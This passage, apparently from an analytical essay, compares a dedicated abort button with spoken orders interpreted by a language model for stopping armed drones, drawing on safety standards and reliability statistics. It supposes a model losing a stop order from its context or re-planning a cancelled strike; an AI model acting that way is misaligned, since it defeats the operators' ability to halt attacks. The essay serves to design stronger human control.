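Engineering standards are more specific. ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. It doesn't apply to missiles, but it records what engineers have learned from factory accidents:

- One action by one person triggers the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function.
- It stays in effect until somebody resets it by hand.
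- Resetting it doesn't restart the machine.

A spoken order to a language model could meet the first of these requirements. It would not easily meet the second, because the order may wait behind the model's other work. The third and fourth are also doubtful, since a model that has accepted a stop order may lose it from its context or plan the same strike again. A button easily meets the first requirement, but its designers still have to make sure it meets the others.

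The analogy fails in one respect, because cutting the power usually leaves a factory press safe but makes a drone fall with its warhead. The standard allows a controlled stop before the power goes off, and the nearest equivalent for a munition is to turn away, circle and make the warhead safe.

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's standard for system safety, and Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow it. The standard grades hazards by severity and probability. Probabilities are hard to estimate for software, so the standard grades software by how much control the software has over something dangerous and whether anything independent can intervene. If a model provides the only way to stop an attack, its developer therefore has to test and analyse it more rigorously than if a separate button could also stop the attack.

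The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Teaching operators to phrase stop orders carefully is training, so it ranks last. A dedicated abort is a safety device, two levels higher.

Test ranges provide the closest precedent for stopping something in flight. Rockets and missiles under test usually carry a flight termination system, which destroys the vehicle or cuts its thrust if it strays towards people. Its receivers and power supply are separate from the guidance system, because the guidance may have failed. American rules for commercial launches require a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence where a failure could cause the most casualties.

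A cheap drone can't carry all this equipment, and a test range has good antennas and no enemy jamming. But it is possible to separate the stop channel from the language model at little cost. If one model interprets both the attack order and the stop order, a single fault can cause a bad attack and prevent anyone from ending it.

### The two channels side by side

The times below are the earlier estimates for one drone at 50 metres a second. They include one second to notice the problem.

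| Criterion | Dedicated abort | Language channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | Yes | No, it depends on the transcript, the model and earlier orders |
| Time | About 4 seconds (185 metres) | About 6 to 9 seconds (300 to 445 metres) |
| Dependence on the link | Needs the radio link | Needs the radio link and a connection to the model |
| Cancelling a part | Only drones or tasks with their own control | Anything the operator can describe and the model understands |
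| Feedback | The drone's reported status | The same, plus the model's account of the new plan, which may be wrong |
| False stops | Accidental presses | Misheard or misread speech |
| Forged stops | The enemy needs a control unit or its radio keys | The same, or a way to get a voice to the microphone |
| Testability | One input in many flight conditions | Countless inputs in the same conditions |

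The dedicated abort is at least as good as the language channel in every row except two. Language is clearly better for cancelling part of a mission, and its feedback lets an operator compare a restated plan with what they meant, which a button doesn't allow.

An enemy who can forge a stop order can block an attack, so an abort has to be easy for the operator to send and impossible for anyone else. Cryptography mostly solves this for a button. The control unit signs its message with a secret key, and the drone automatically checks the signature in a few milliseconds. With speech, the ground station would sign whatever command its software recognised, even if it came from a recording or a cloned voice played over the unit's radio. It makes sense to demand more proof of identity for amendments than for stops, because a forged amendment could send the drones at friendly troops, whereas a forged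 stop wastes an attack.

### Three thousand stop orders

Suppose an armed force wants to show that a stop order fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence, the tester needs a run so long that a system with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

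0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, ten times the 300 needed to show a rate below one in a hundred. With one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 trials, and with two, about 6,300.

A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and even one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 74% chance.

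A computer can run 3,000 trials of a language channel overnight by playing recorded orders to the software and checking which commands come out. Choosing the recordings is harder, because the result holds only for the kinds of phrasing, voice and noise that the testers sampled.

Suppose the test phrases resemble 95% of what operators really say, and the system fails on one in 1,000 of those. The other 5% are things that nobody thought of, such as "no, no, not that one", and the system fails on a fifth of them. The overall failure rate is then

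0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

or about one in 90. The test result would be correct, and the stop order would still be eleven times less reliable than it suggested.

Trials also aren't independent when they come from the same people. If 30 soldiers each record 100 orders, the software may fail repeatedly on one soldier's accent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of recordings per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. With m = 100 and a modest r of 0.05, the 3,000 recordings count as only about 500 independent ones, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 170. Playing one recording 3,000 times counts as a single trial if the software always responds the same way to the same input.

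Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests, to confirm that its critical safety features haven't got worse. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may understand most sentences better but a few worse. Testers can reuse the recordings, but they will need new ones if developers tune the software to pass them.

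The best way to collect realistic phrases would probably be to have soldiers run simulated attacks in which a school bus appears unexpectedly, and to record what they shout. Nobody should tell them beforehand which words to use.

Showing that an abort button fails less than once in 1,000 times in real dives, over real radios, would also take about 3,000 trials. But a button press is the same every time, so engineers can test the button, the radio and the autopilot routine separately and combine the results. Two independent receivers that each fail 3% of the time both fail only 0.09% of the time (0.03²), and about 100 failure-free trials are enough to support the 3% figure for one of them. Range engineers similarly rely on tests of parts, duplication and analysis, because launching 3,000 rockets is impractical. Testing the parts is much less informative with a language model, because whether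 "leave it" works depends on the combination of the transcript, the mission so far and the model.

### When a sentence beats a button

Language compares best with buttons when an order applies to only some of the drones in a large group. Suppose an operator has forty drones in the air and wants to stop ten of them. The first button press takes effect after 3.7 seconds, and finding and pressing each further control takes another 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), so the last of the ten turns away after about 17 seconds. If the operator says, "Everyone north of the river, break off," and software sends the commands together, all ten turn away in 6 to 9 seconds. On these figures, speech becomes faster than buttons somewhere between three and five drones.

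Speech also works when the operator is driving, carrying a casualty or wearing thick gloves. It needs no menus, which people forget under stress. An operator can express a condition that no designer thought of, such as "not while the bus is there", and a soldier with an hour of training already knows how to say it.

Most of these advantages don't require a language model at the moment of stopping. Designers can give each task its own control, so that one press cancels the bridge strike whether it involves two drones or twenty. If the operator's hands are busy, a detector that listens for a few fixed words is enough. The operator can also stop every drone at once, then say in ordinary sentences which ones should carry on. If the munitions can break off and attack again, this uses some battery and perhaps loses the element of surprise.

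Buttons are a poor substitute for language when the operator has only seconds to stop a group of drones that nobody defined in advance and must let the others continue. In a large operation, for example, some drones may be defending troops under attack while others are heading for a road that has filled with refugees. The need for such orders is a reason to improve the language channel, but a poor one for depending on it, because the evidence on partial countermands is weakest for this kind of order.

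### A combined design

A weapon can have both channels and use each for the tasks it suits best. No published system seems to work exactly this way, but all the parts exist in some form.

1. **A button.** One physical control aborts every attack, and each task on the screen has its own. A press goes to the radio without passing through the model.
2. **Fixed words.** A detector listens for "abort" and sends the same message as the button. It misses some words in noise, so it doesn't replace the button.
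3. **No confirmation for stops.** The drones break off as soon as they receive the message, then report separately that they have received it, turned away and made their warheads safe.
4. **Sentences for everything else.** The model turns an amendment into a revised task list, with the changes marked. The operator approves it before it takes effect.
5. **Break off when in doubt.** If a sentence might cancel an attack, the drones concerned turn away first, and the system asks afterwards.
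6. **A deliberate restart.** Attacking again takes a separate action by a person, and neither the model nor another drone can do it for them.

To keep a cancelled strike from coming back, the design also needs version checks, a protected list and ordinary software that removes the cancelled task from the list the model receives.

Whether to act without confirmation depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the operator really meant "stop", L the harm from missing a real stop and C the cost of stopping by mistake. Stopping at once is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

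p > C ÷ (C + L)

If missing a real abort order is 99 times as bad as aborting by mistake, the drones should abort whenever the chance that the operator meant to give the order exceeds 1%. If the drones are protecting troops and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Ameri and colleagues, who require confirmation of every abort, in effect treat a mistaken abort as very harmful. The harm is small for a munition that can attack again.

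The fifth rule could become a nuisance. If the model treats every ambiguous sentence as a possible cancellation, drones will keep turning away when the operator is only talking to a colleague, and soldiers will look for a way to disable the rule. A push-to-talk switch would prevent much of this, but it would occupy one of the operator's hands again. The fixed-word detector could stay active when the switch is off.

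The approval step in the fourth rule also has a weakness, because people who approve long lists under pressure tend to stop reading them. Keeping the list short and marking only what has changed should help. A glance may be enough to check four drones and three tasks, but with forty drones the operator may approve a mistake without seeing it.

### Failures that both channels share

Adding a second channel protects only against failures that the two don't share. Let s be the probability of a failure that blocks both, such as a jammed link, b the probability that the button fails for its own reasons and v the same for the voice. If b and v are independent, a stop order fails with probability

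s + (1 − s) × b × v

If s = 1%, b = 0.1% and v = 5%, the order fails 1.10% of the time with the button alone and 1.00% of the time with both channels, so adding the voice channel removes little of the risk. It is still worth having for an operator who can't reach the button, but the designers would gain more by reducing s, for example with expiring permission.

Besides being vulnerable to jamming, both channels depend on somebody noticing the problem. If the operator looks up five seconds late, the munition has flown another 250 metres whichever channel is used. The video can also lag. With a one-second delay, the munition is 50 metres closer to the target than it appears, and both cut-off distances grow by 50 metres. The operator may also be watching the wrong drone's video and stop that drone instead.

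Neither channel can land a munition or make its warhead safe if the designers didn't provide for that.
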